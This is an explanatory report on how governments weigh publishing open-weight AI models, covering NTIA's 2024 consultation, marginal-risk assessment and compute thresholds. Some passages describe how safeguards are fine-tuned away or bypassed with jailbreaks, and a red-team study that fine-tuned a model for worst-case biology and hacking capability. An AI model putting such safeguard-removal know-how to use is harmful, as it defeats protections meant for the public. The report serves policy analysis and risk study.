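# Open-weight foundation models: how governments weigh safety, competition, environmental and community effects

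## What is an open-weight model, and what changes when its weights are published?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that determine a model's output. The term usually refers to foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks, such as writing text, producing code or describing images. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the weights, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France and Nvidia in the United States. After publication, many more people have the model, and the developer loses most of its control over what they do with it. Governments therefore have to decide whether to encourage, monitor or limit such releases, weighing misuse, competition, energy use and the effects on particular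 communities.

### Weights, training, inference and fine-tuning

A foundation model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them. The weights are arbitrary before training. During training, the developer runs the model on a huge number of examples, compares its output with the right answer, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the examples total trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The weights store what the model has learned by the end of training.

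Inference is running the finished model. A user sends a request, and the program combines the text with the weights to produce the answer one token at a time. The weights stay the same. Fine-tuning changes them again by training the model further on new data, such as medical records or text in a language that the original data hardly covered. Fine-tuning costs a small part of what the first training cost, and the gap between the two costs will probably widen, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce.

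Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in the autumn of 2026, shows how large these models can be. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters (for present purposes, weights), of which about 104 billion are active in any one inference step. The two figures differ because the model uses a design called mixture of experts. The developer divides most of the weights into groups, the "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. This saves a great deal of computation but no memory, because the next token may need different experts and so the whole set has to be loaded.

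At the common precision of two bytes per weight, 2.8 trillion weights take up about 5.6 terabytes. At half a byte per weight, which loses some precision, they take up about 1.4 terabytes. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, gives both figures and concludes that a machine with consumer graphics cards has practically no chance of running the model. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, its July 2026 model of the same size. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends running K3 on eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips or eight of AMD's MI355X, and says it needs at least sixteen of Nvidia's slightly older B200. Anyone may download a model of this size, but running it takes the equipment of a company or a university.

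K3.1 Pro is another example of further training, though few outsiders could match its scale. Moonshot AI started from K3's weights and continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, this training covered hundreds of domains.

### From hosted access to full publication

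Open-weight and closed-weight models learn and run in the same way, but they differ in what the developer releases. The developer of a fully closed model gives users only the model's answers. Users type into a website or connect their software through an API (application programming interface), and the weights stay on the developer's servers.

Partial access falls between that and publication. A developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers, or it can widen access in stages, leaving time to find problems before each new stage. NTIA cites an estimate that serious research into a model's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. Commercial timetables are shorter. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights less than two weeks later. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*,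 reports that the company did cut hacking data before publishing the weights, to reduce one risk.

At the next level of openness, developers publish the weights, usually on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and usually without the data or the full training code. The most open developers publish those as well. A public consortium in Switzerland did this with a national model it trained on public supercomputers, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

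People often call any model with published weights "open source", which causes confusion. Source code is the text from which a programmer can rebuild a program, whereas weights are closer to the finished product. Someone who has the weights can run, probe and alter them, but cannot see what went into them or recreate them from scratch. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, therefore also asks for information about the training data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied this information.

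Open-weight and open-source models also differ in their licences. The OSI's conditions forbid discrimination against particular groups or fields of activity, but many open-weight licences include such discrimination. Under the Kimi K3 licence, a company that sells access to models as a service must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of the model if its group takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the clause and credits Moonshot for consistently writing "open weight" rather than "open source". K3.1 Pro has its own licence, listed under the model's name on its Hugging Face page (Moonshot AI, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*).

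Other developers attach fewer conditions. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, lists GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, under a custom licence and K2-Horizon, from the developer IFM, under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits nearly any use. A permissive licence alone does not make a model open source in the OSI's sense, since the data may be missing. Where a law favours "open source" models, the number that qualify depends on which meaning the law adopts.

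### What publication changes

Most visibly, publishing a model's weights leads other people to adapt the model. They fine-tune it, compress it to fit smaller machines (quantization), remove weights that contribute little (pruning) or merge it with another model. They can do so without the original developer's knowledge or consent. Developers have built more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn report.

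The same freedom extends to safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Someone who holds the weights can train the safeguards away and share the altered copy, so one skilled person can remove them for many others. Safeguards can also weaken by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data wore them down. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.ai, which has a stake in the matter because it publishes open-weight models. The framework adds that altering and running the largest models takes so much computing power and expertise that the danger from those models comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

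Users of closed-weight models also get around safeguards, either with cleverly worded requests ("jailbreaks") or through the fine-tuning that some developers sell as a service. But the developer of a closed-weight model can respond by blocking the account or fixing the weakness for every user at once. It is harder to estimate the marginal risk of publishing weights, which is the danger it adds to what closed-weight models and other technology already make possible.

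Publication also lets people run a model on computers they control. A hospital or a bank can then use it on confidential records without sending them to the developer, and people without a reliable internet connection can use it too. Who can do this depends heavily on the model's size. Meta's Muse Glimmer, published in August 2026, runs on a Mac or on a PC with a single graphics card, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* (2026). Kimi K3 is too large for that, so most people who want it will rent it. Willison counted seven companies offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day its weights came out. Their customers still send data to an outside company, though not to Moonshot.

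Small models account for most downloads. Among models of known size, those with fewer than one billion parameters make up 83 percent of all downloads to date, and those above 100 billion make up 1 percent, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of Hugging Face's summer report. Download counts are a poor guide to use, since one hosting company can download a large model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Still, they suggest that private, local use mostly involves small models, while much of the worry about misuse concerns large ones.

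A company that hosts its own model can keep records of requests, notice patterns of abuse and trace an incident to an account. Once the weights are public, it can do none of this for the copies that others run. Whoever runs a copy can also leave out the marks that identify text or images as AI-generated. Large models are a partial exception to this loss of control. They tend to run in commercial data centres, as NTIA observes, and legal measures such as takedown requests can target those centres, but not a small model on a private laptop.

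Finally, nobody can take the weights back. A developer can delete them from Hugging Face, but people who have already downloaded them can keep sharing them. Mistral published Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to remove it from. Tse and colleagues call this an asymmetry, because a developer can open a closed-weight model at any time but can never close an open one. If someone discovers a flaw after publication, the developer can issue a better version, but each user decides whether to install it. Many users value this permanence. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists the ability to own and control decisions about how a model is used as one reason for adopting open models.

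### Who publishes weights in late 2026

Chinese companies publish the most capable open-weight models. The table lists the highest-ranked model from each of the top nine developers in *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, a ranking of large models by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as of 20 November 2026. The score is a statistical estimate of general capability based on many tests.

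| Developer | Model | Total parameters | Active at inference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 341 |
| Tencent | Hy4 | 774 billion | 50 billion | 327 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash 1017 | 552 billion | 16 billion | 324 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 323 |
| InclusionAI | Ling 3.1 Flash 1019 | 560 billion | 25 billion | 322 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 321 |
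| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 billion | 6 billion | 320 |
| StepFun | Step 5 Preview | 600 billion | 27 billion | 318 |
| MiniMax | M3.1-Flash | 428 billion | 23 billion | 318 |

Moonshot leads, and the other scores are close together. Alibaba's model scores 320 with less than a tenth of the parameters of K3.1 Pro. Parameter count is therefore at best a rough guide to what an open-weight model can do, which matters for any rule that uses it to set a threshold.

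The largest recent release outside China is Mistral Large 4, a one-trillion-parameter model whose weights Mistral published at the end of October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). In the United States, Nvidia (Nemotron 3), Thinking Machines Lab (Inkling) and Arcee AI (Trinity-Large) have trained large models of their own, which is unusual. 华尔街见闻 reports that most American open models above 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Thinking Machines released a smaller model, Inkling 2 Mini, on 20 November (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

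The gap between the best open-weight and closed-weight models depends on the measure. When K3.1 Pro appeared in October, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on another of its indexes, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called it the first time that an open-weight model, or one about to become so, had scored this high against the frontier. 问舟 reports that it came first among open-weight models but only thirteenth overall in Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 real working sessions with the model. Estimates of the capability lag, the time between a capability appearing in a closed-weight model and in an open-weight one, are more consistent. Hugging Face's autumn report puts it at two to five months, and Mozilla at a little over four.

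### The choices open to a government

A lag of a few months leaves little time to deliberate, and no later decision can undo a release. NTIA also warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after a model with the dangerous capability exists or is public. Governments have three broad options. They can restrict publication by forbidding or limiting the release of weights they judge too dangerous. They can monitor it by gathering evidence on what published models can do and keeping the ability to act if the risks grow. Or they can promote it by accepting open release as the norm and supporting those who publish weights.

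## What have governments asked the public about open weights, and what did they leave out?

In 2024 the United States asked the public whether to restrict, monitor or promote open weights. Section 4.6 of the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 required the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), to consult companies, academics, civil society and others. NTIA then had to report to the President on the risks, benefits and "other implications" of publishing weights, and recommend policy. NTIA opened the consultation on 26 February 2024 with a Federal Register notice, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), and gave the public until 27 March to reply.

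The order covered "dual-use" foundation models, which it defined as those that have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. The consultation therefore started from a definition focused on security, although NTIA's questions went well beyond it.

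### The nine questions

NTIA posed nine numbered questions, most of them with several parts.

| No. | Subject | Some of the points NTIA raised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meaning of "open" and "widely available" | How many recipients make weights widely available; how long open models take to match closed ones |
| 2 | Risks compared with closed weights | Security, privacy, equity in services such as health care and housing |
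| 3 | Benefits compared with closed weights | Competition, research, safety, equity, human rights |
| 4 | Other components | Whether publishing data or code as well changes the risks and benefits |
| 5 | Technical matters | Tests, safeguards, and ways to regain control of published weights |
| 6 | Law and business | Licences, lessons from open-source software, competition in other industries |
| 7 | Ways to govern | Voluntary, national and international measures; the duties of hosting sites |
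| 8 | Planning for change | Whether a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training will stay useful |
| 9 | Anything else | Other issues or technologies that NTIA should consider |

None of the nine questions covers electricity, water, emissions or the people who live near data centres. Commenters could still raise these subjects, because Question 9 was open-ended, the notice invited input on relevant questions it had not listed, and the order's phrase "other implications" could cover almost anything. But they had to think of such effects themselves and then explain how they related to publishing weights.

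NTIA did ask about particular communities in questions 2 and 3. It asked whether open models could reduce or advance equity in health care, education, criminal justice and housing. It had in mind the people AI systems assess, such as patients, tenants and defendants.

### What the commenters wanted

NTIA (2024) received 332 written comments. Many commenters wanted open models to be judged by their marginal risk. Researchers from Stanford and Princeton asked for this in a letter published by Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI. Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the US Chamber of Commerce also asked for it, and NTIA adopted the approach.

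Those who agreed on the method still disagreed on policy. The software company Databricks wanted developers to be free to publish even the most capable models. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, found that the available evidence did not justify restrictions. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, cited earlier disputes over encryption, another technology with both civilian and military uses. It argued that restrictions would slow innovation and make the United States less competitive without reducing the risk.

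Others favoured limits, or at least preparation for them. The risk analyst Anthony Barrett proposed staged release, in which developers would first offer a model under controlled access and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerged after a sufficient time. The research organisation RAND thought controlled access could deliver many of the benefits of publication at less risk. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security opposed immediate export controls but wanted the government to have them ready for models with dangerous biological capabilities. It cited Evo, a model of DNA whose developer had left out viruses that infect humans. Less than a month after its release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about those viruses' protein shells.

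OpenAI had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its models, and it wrote that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. NTIA accepted this account but also concluded from it that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available.

Companies' views often matched their business. OpenAI sold access to closed models, while Meta, Databricks and Stability AI published weights. Their arguments could still be right, but this is a reason to rely more on the evidence in their letters than on the number of companies on each side.

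The ACLU (2024), writing with the Center for American Progress and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, argued that openness helps outsiders examine models that affect people's rights and opportunities. The coalition defined openness as access to data, code and model design as well as weights. It warned that large developers might profit from open collaboration and withdraw once smaller rivals depended on them. It also observed that open models can compete only if someone hosts them at scale, which the big cloud companies have no obligation to do. According to Tech Policy Press, the Federal Trade Commission saw similar benefits and gave a similar warning about companies that use partial or temporary openness to consolidate power.

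Several other groups wanted to allow open release but did not see it as a complete answer. The Open Technology Institute (2024), a programme of the think tank New America, worried that closed models were extending the power of a few leading technology companies. MLCommons, an industry consortium whose members included both open and closed developers, considered published weights necessary for building safety tests. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group (2024) recommended a measured approach that would allow access controls where safety or security required them.

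Answers about the capability lag varied widely. The Center for AI Policy put it at about a year and a half, and Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI cited cases of eight and ten months, while Meta replied that no general estimate was possible. Hugging Face estimates a lag of two to five months for 2026, which is shorter than any of these figures.

### The report of July 2024

NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024, drawing on the comments, two public events and other research. The report sorted the effects of publishing weights into four subjects and added a chapter on uncertainty.

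Under public safety, NTIA weighed the risks of weapons and cyberattacks against the value of open models for cyber defence, safety research and independent audits. Under geopolitics, it compared the risk that rival states would use American models for military purposes with the influence the United States gains when other countries build on its technology. The chapter on society covered abusive images, political fakes, disinformation and discrimination, as well as outsiders' ability to test models for bias. On competition, NTIA expected open weights to help companies that build products on models, but not to change competition much at the frontier, where the cost of computing keeps most companies out.

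NTIA's firmest finding of added harm was that open models had increased the danger from sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images of adults, beyond what closed models and existing technology posed. The models responsible were small. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, has 860 million parameters, far below the minimum size in the executive order's definition. That minimum excluded the models behind the clearest case of harm, and it would also exclude the small models that account for most downloads today.

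NTIA found too little evidence to say whether the risks of publication exceeded the benefits, either for the other subjects or overall. It then compared three policies.

The government could restrict open weights through bans, export controls, licensing or compulsory staged release. This might keep dangerous capabilities from criminals and rival states. It would also hamper safety research and could drive investment abroad, and other countries could still publish weights. Some commenters added that publishing weights is a form of speech protected by the US Constitution. Monitoring would give the government time to build expertise and aim its measures at specific risks, but it would cost public money and burden companies with disclosures. Promoting open weights, for example through subsidies or government purchasing, would impose the fewest rules and do the most for research and small businesses.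 But NTIA feared that it would also leave the government less able to understand or respond to new risks.

NTIA recommended monitoring and advised against restricting weights at that time, but it left open the possibility of restricting some kinds of model later. It reasoned in part that a ban would cut off evidence, because outsiders learn much of what they know about these models by studying published ones.

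The recommended programme had three steps. First, the government would collect evidence by supporting research, encouraging or requiring audits, and testing the leading closed models, since their abilities indicate what open models will later be able to do. It would also keep a list of possible risks, each with indicators to watch, thresholds for concern and responses prepared in advance. Second, officials would evaluate the evidence. They would track how far open models lag behind closed ones, a gap NTIA called the "policymaking runway", and consider more than a model's size, since Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on a number of tests. Third, the government would act only when the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. Even then, it might be better to control a dangerous material or improve the filters on a social network than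 to restrict the weights.

An appendix applies the method to a hypothetical model that helps someone make a weapon. Officials would ask how much training the person still needs and how hard the materials are to buy. If the model helps only people with a specialised doctorate, and the materials are heavily regulated, the government would do nothing. If someone with a master's degree could succeed with materials that a specialist supplier can sell without legal restrictions, the government would consider limiting either the model or the materials. NTIA left the real thresholds to experts in each field. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks, so the programme depended on future hiring and funding.

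In *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024), the Open Technology Institute welcomed the NTIA report's broad approach and its account of the benefits of openness.

### Energy and local effects in the report and the letters

The report has no heading on energy, water or local effects, and its text and 286 endnotes barely mention them. NTIA lists environmental conservation as a field where researchers can use open models. An endnote mentions energy among the needs left out of an estimate of what Meta's AI chips cost. The report discusses data centres as places where large models can be subject to legal demands, and as infrastructure a country needs for its own AI industry. The word "water" appears only in the titles of cited works on planning under uncertainty.

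The marginal-risk test may explain part of this omission. NTIA counted only effects that differ between open and closed models, and training a given model takes the same electricity whether or not the developer later publishes the weights. But publishing them can reduce later energy use if other developers adapt the model instead of training their own, or increase it if many more people run the model. NTIA did not examine these effects, although they would count under its test.

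NTIA's method could have covered them, because the agency wanted the list of risks to include social as well as technical indicators. One indicator could have been the electricity that copies of open models consume. Measuring it would have been hard, because nobody has a complete record of who runs a published model.

At least three commenters raised resource use without being asked. The digital rights group Access Now called for AI that is sustainable and "resource-friendly", according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. Access Now also asked NTIA to consider how models affect marginalised communities and how those communities intersect with the Global South. These concerns apply equally to closed models, so on their own they are not a reason for or against publishing weights. NTIA's report quotes Access Now on another subject, the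 removal of safeguards to produce disinformation and abuse.

Hugging Face made a claim specific to open weights when it answered the question about forms of access, writing that running a model on a local device has "environment, portability, and privacy benefits". It gave no measurement there and did not say what it was comparing local use with. A small model on a phone may well use less electricity than a large one in a data centre, but much of that difference comes from model size, and closed models can be small too.

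GitHub wrote that researchers had credited open models with helping them make AI that needs fewer resources and runs on cheaper hardware. It gave the example of QLoRA, a method for fine-tuning compressed models. NTIA cited this as a benefit to research but did not go on to discuss its environmental effects. Access to weights makes such work easier, but more efficient methods may not lower total energy use, since cheaper AI may lead people to use more of it.

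### After the change of administration

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, less than six months after NTIA's report appeared. NTIA had only given advice, so there was no rule to repeal. But the revocation ended section 4.2(a) of the order, which required developers of powerful models to give the government certain safety-test results. NTIA had named that section as a step towards the evidence it wanted. Policy remained consistent with NTIA's advice to leave weights unrestricted. The new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, which brought policy closer to promoting them than to NTIA's middle course of monitoring them without restricting them.

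The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked for views on that plan in February 2025. It listed about twenty topics for comment rather than numbered questions, including open-source development, data centres, and energy consumption and efficiency. Energy was on the list this time, but as a separate topic, and the office did not ask whether publishing weights raises or lowers energy use. It also did not mention water or people living near data centres. The White House counted more than 10,000 comments, about thirty times as many as NTIA had received.

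The European Commission ran a narrower consultation on general-purpose AI, the EU's term for models of this kind, from 22 April to 22 May 2025. The EU had already passed its AI Act, and the Commission was preparing guidelines on how to apply it. The Commission asked which models count as general-purpose, how to estimate the computing used in training, and when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties. The last question is important for open weights because people other than the original developer often modify them. The consultation covered the reach of legal duties and did not ask the public to weigh the overall benefits and drawbacks of publishing weights.

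### Who answers, and who does not

The endnotes to NTIA's report cite about fifty of the commenters: AI developers and other technology companies, trade associations, investors, think tanks, university researchers, and groups working on civil rights, privacy, health or child protection. None of the fifty is an electricity or water utility, an environmental organisation or a group of people living near a data centre. Such bodies may be among the 280 or so commenters NTIA did not cite, but any comments they made had no visible effect on the report.

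The form of the consultation made this outcome likely. NTIA asked about the secure storage of weights, incompatible licences and computing thresholds, and organisations with policy staff can answer such questions within thirty days. A residents' group would first have had to come across a notice about model weights and connect it to its own power bills. Such groups more often go to planning boards and utility regulators, which can rule on a particular site or tariff but not on whether a developer publishes its weights.

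## How do governments measure the risk that publishing weights adds?

NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk that publishing the weights adds compared with not publishing them. If a new open model gives a fraudster advice they could find with any search engine, publishing it adds little risk, however harmful the advice is. The situation without the release is the baseline, and much of the disagreement about open weights comes from people choosing different baselines.

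### The three conditions and their origin

NTIA counted a risk or benefit as marginal if it met three conditions:

1. It differs in size between open-weight and closed-weight models.
2. It is greater than for other technology, such as search engines, and for AI models too small to meet the executive order's definition.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above what models with public weights already make possible.

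The third condition matters most to a government considering restricting publication, since a restriction can do little about weights that people have already downloaded. NTIA wanted the test to prevent rules that treat open models more harshly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It did not accept that the existence of one unsafe model makes it wise to publish another.

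Other industries make similar comparisons. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of European transport regulation, where a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of comparison into a method for assessing open weights. The paper is dated 27 February 2024, the day after NTIA opened its consultation. Its 25 authors included employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which publish or host open models, and several of the 25 signed the letter that recommended the approach to NTIA. An earlier brief by some of the same researchers had proposed comparing open models with closed ones or with older technology, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings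 of a meeting on openness in AI.

The method borrows from computer security and has six steps. The analyst describes the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then estimates the risk that exists without open models and lists the existing defences. The analyst next assesses the evidence that open models add to the risk and how easy it would be to defend against the added risk, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties. Defences matter because they can cancel a gain in capability. For example, a model that writes convincing phishing emails adds little risk if spam filters catch its emails as often as those that people write.

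Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found that six were incomplete. An incomplete study may still describe the danger accurately, but it cannot show on its own that publishing weights increased it.

Putting numbers on the steps is harder. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has analysts first estimate the risk if nobody used language models, based on the frequency of similar past events, case studies and expert judgement. They then repeat the estimate with language models in use and take the difference.

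### A worked example

As an example with invented figures, suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of online fraud. With search engines and other ordinary tools, 100 of them succeed. If they can also use closed-weight models, whose safeguards block most of their requests, 120 succeed. The best open-weight models already in circulation raise the number to 280. A developer now wants to publish a slightly better open-weight model, which would raise it to 300.

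| Baseline | Successful frauds a year | Added by the new release |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools only | 100 | 200 |
| Closed-weight models as well | 120 | 180 |
| Published open-weight models as well | 280 | 20 |

A critic who says the new model allows 180 more frauds than closed-weight models do and a developer who says publishing it adds 20 can both be right. Applying NTIA's three conditions together gives the developer's figure, because the older open models would stay in circulation even if this release were blocked.

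Suppose the government permits any release that adds fewer than 25 frauds a year compared with the best models already public. Ten developers publish in turn, and each release adds 20. The government approves all ten, and annual frauds rise from 280 to 480 without anyone breaking the rule. If the government had kept the baseline at 280 and capped the total increase at 100, the fifth release would have reached the cap and the sixth would have exceeded it.

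A limit expressed as a percentage would be looser still. The first release increases fraud by about 7 percent, and ten such increases in a row would take the number from 280 to about 558. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute figures for another reason: a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The example also assumes that the number of attempts stays at 1,000. If the new model were so easy to use that another 200 people tried, 30 percent of 1,200 would succeed, or 360. The release would then add 80 frauds instead of 20, with no change in the model's capabilities. Williams and colleagues note more generally that a model no more capable than its rivals can still add risk if harm grows with the number of users. It can also add risk if people can cause more harm with two models together than with either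 alone.

### Objections and replies

The choice of baseline affects the results of real risk assessments. Before OpenAI published its two gpt-oss models in 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared it with three open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed-weight o3. The fine-tuned model performed worse than o3 overall, but slightly better than the open-weight models in biology.

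Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what a determined user might get through jailbreaks. This raised the closed-weight baseline and made gpt-oss look less dangerous by comparison. They did not give the rival open models the same fine-tuning as gpt-oss, which lowered the open-weight baseline and made gpt-oss look more dangerous. They disclosed both choices, and both are defensible, but a team that chose differently could have reached a different answer with the same model.

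One remedy is to state the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently say which they use. Reporting both would remove the ambiguity, but officials would still have to decide which one to act on. The models already public are the right comparison for a decision about a single release, but governments usually make rules that cover many releases. In the example, a rule that stopped all ten would prevent 200 frauds a year. It would prevent fewer if some of the developers worked in countries that did not adopt it.

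The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk over successive releases can add up to a large one, even if each seems acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers use inconsistent and shifting baselines, so total risk could rise undetected. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging an open-weight release by comparison with earlier ones. Tse and colleagues keep the comparison but recommend periodic reviews of whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. A fixed baseline like the one in the example would give those reviews a constant point of comparison.

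Publishing a model may also weaken the safeguards on other models. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks took competitors' models into account. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, allows the company to adjust security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public ones with weaker protection. Anyone who assesses only the new open model would miss this effect.

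NTIA warned that evidence of harm may arrive too late, because most research on what open models can do uses models that are already public. Acting without that evidence, however, may block a harmless model. Tests like OpenAI's help because a developer can run them before publication. But they measure what a model can do, and NTIA doubted that any test could anticipate all the ways people would use it. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not cover risks nobody has thought of.

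### Capability lag and early warning

Closed-weight models also give governments early evidence of what open-weight models will probably be able to do later, since open-weight models usually catch up. The capability lag, which NTIA calls the "policymaking runway", is the time a government has to prepare, because restrictions on weights work best before any open model has the capability.

The lag between closed-weight and open-weight models on one test is the time from when a closed model first reaches a given score to when an open model first matches it. A single test can mislead, so the research group Epoch AI combines 39 tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares the best open and closed models over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this index to put the lag at about a year. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026)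 cites research that found a lag of 6 to 12 months, while Hugging Face's more recent estimate is 2 to 5 months.

Open models' average lag behind closed models across many tests can be much longer than their lag in the one skill that matters for a particular threat. There may be no lag if a capability first appears in an open model, as could happen with specialised biology models.

Even a reliable estimate of the lag between closed-weight and open-weight models helps only if the government can act within that time. Suppose the lag is four months and a new rule takes a year to make. To have the rule ready by the time open-weight models reached a capability that officials feared, they would have to start eight months before even closed-weight models had it. They would therefore need thresholds set well below that level.

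NTIA's indicators and thresholds could provide early warning of risk. The indicators would include technical ones, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate its surroundings, and social ones, such as how widely people use a system.

In NTIA's hypothetical weapon case, the indicators measure how much expertise a person still needs and how hard the materials are to buy, rather than how much a model improves on last year's. Ten small improvements would eventually add up to cross the threshold, which partly answers the objection that small increases in risk accumulate. Marginal risk would then help officials decide whether restricting weights would reduce the risk.

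Tse and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for open-weight models than for closed-weight ones, because developers cannot monitor or withdraw open-weight models. They would judge a model by what a well-resourced user could make it do through fine-tuning. They would also scale testing to how the model compares with the best closed-weight models, from the heaviest testing for releases that surpass them to light checks for those far behind. This saves effort, but it brings back the problem of a shifting baseline, because as closed-weight models improve, an open model of a given capability moves into a lighter testing category without becoming any safer.

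### Why size and training compute are weak thresholds

Governments have often used simpler measures. The 2023 executive order relied partly on parameter counts. NTIA asked in its consultation about a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, and the EU's AI Act uses 10^25. Such numbers are easy to write into law, and a developer can estimate them before training begins, whereas capabilities can be tested only once a model exists.

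Parameter counts are the weaker of the two measures. NTIA noted that some tools for designing biological molecules have only hundreds of millions of parameters. The count for a mixture-of-experts model also depends on whether it includes all the parameters or only those active at each step.

Training compute is a better guide to general capability, but the connection weakens over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives several reasons. Better algorithms reach the same performance with less computation. Developers can also train a smaller model on a larger one's output, a method called distillation, and get comparable capabilities while staying below the threshold. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute, so it can change what a model does while barely changing the total.

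Another gap is inference, the computation a model uses to answer requests. A model can often solve harder problems if it uses more computation on each request, but none of the legal thresholds that *Beyond Training* (2026) compares attaches a duty to inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could undermine the use of training-compute thresholds altogether, although the gains from many inference techniques level off. It suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) would convert unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. That method suits closed-weight models, whose developers run the inference, but each user of an open-weight model decides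 how much inference to use, so nobody can add it up in advance.

More fundamentally, neither model size nor training compute can measure the risk that publication adds, because both are the same whether or not the developer publishes the weights. They can still help officials choose which models to examine, which is how NTIA proposed to use compute.

### Can the same test cover benefits, energy and local effects?

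NTIA applied its conditions to benefits as well as risks. The baseline for a benefit is what people could already do with a hosted closed-weight model or an older open one. Risks and benefits need the same baseline because a release only slightly better than existing open models may add little risk and little benefit. Comparing its small added risk with the benefits of all open models would unfairly favour publication, while comparing its small added benefit with the risks of all open models would unfairly favour restriction. Kapoor and colleagues say their method can't weigh risks against benefits or account for the downsides of not publishing.

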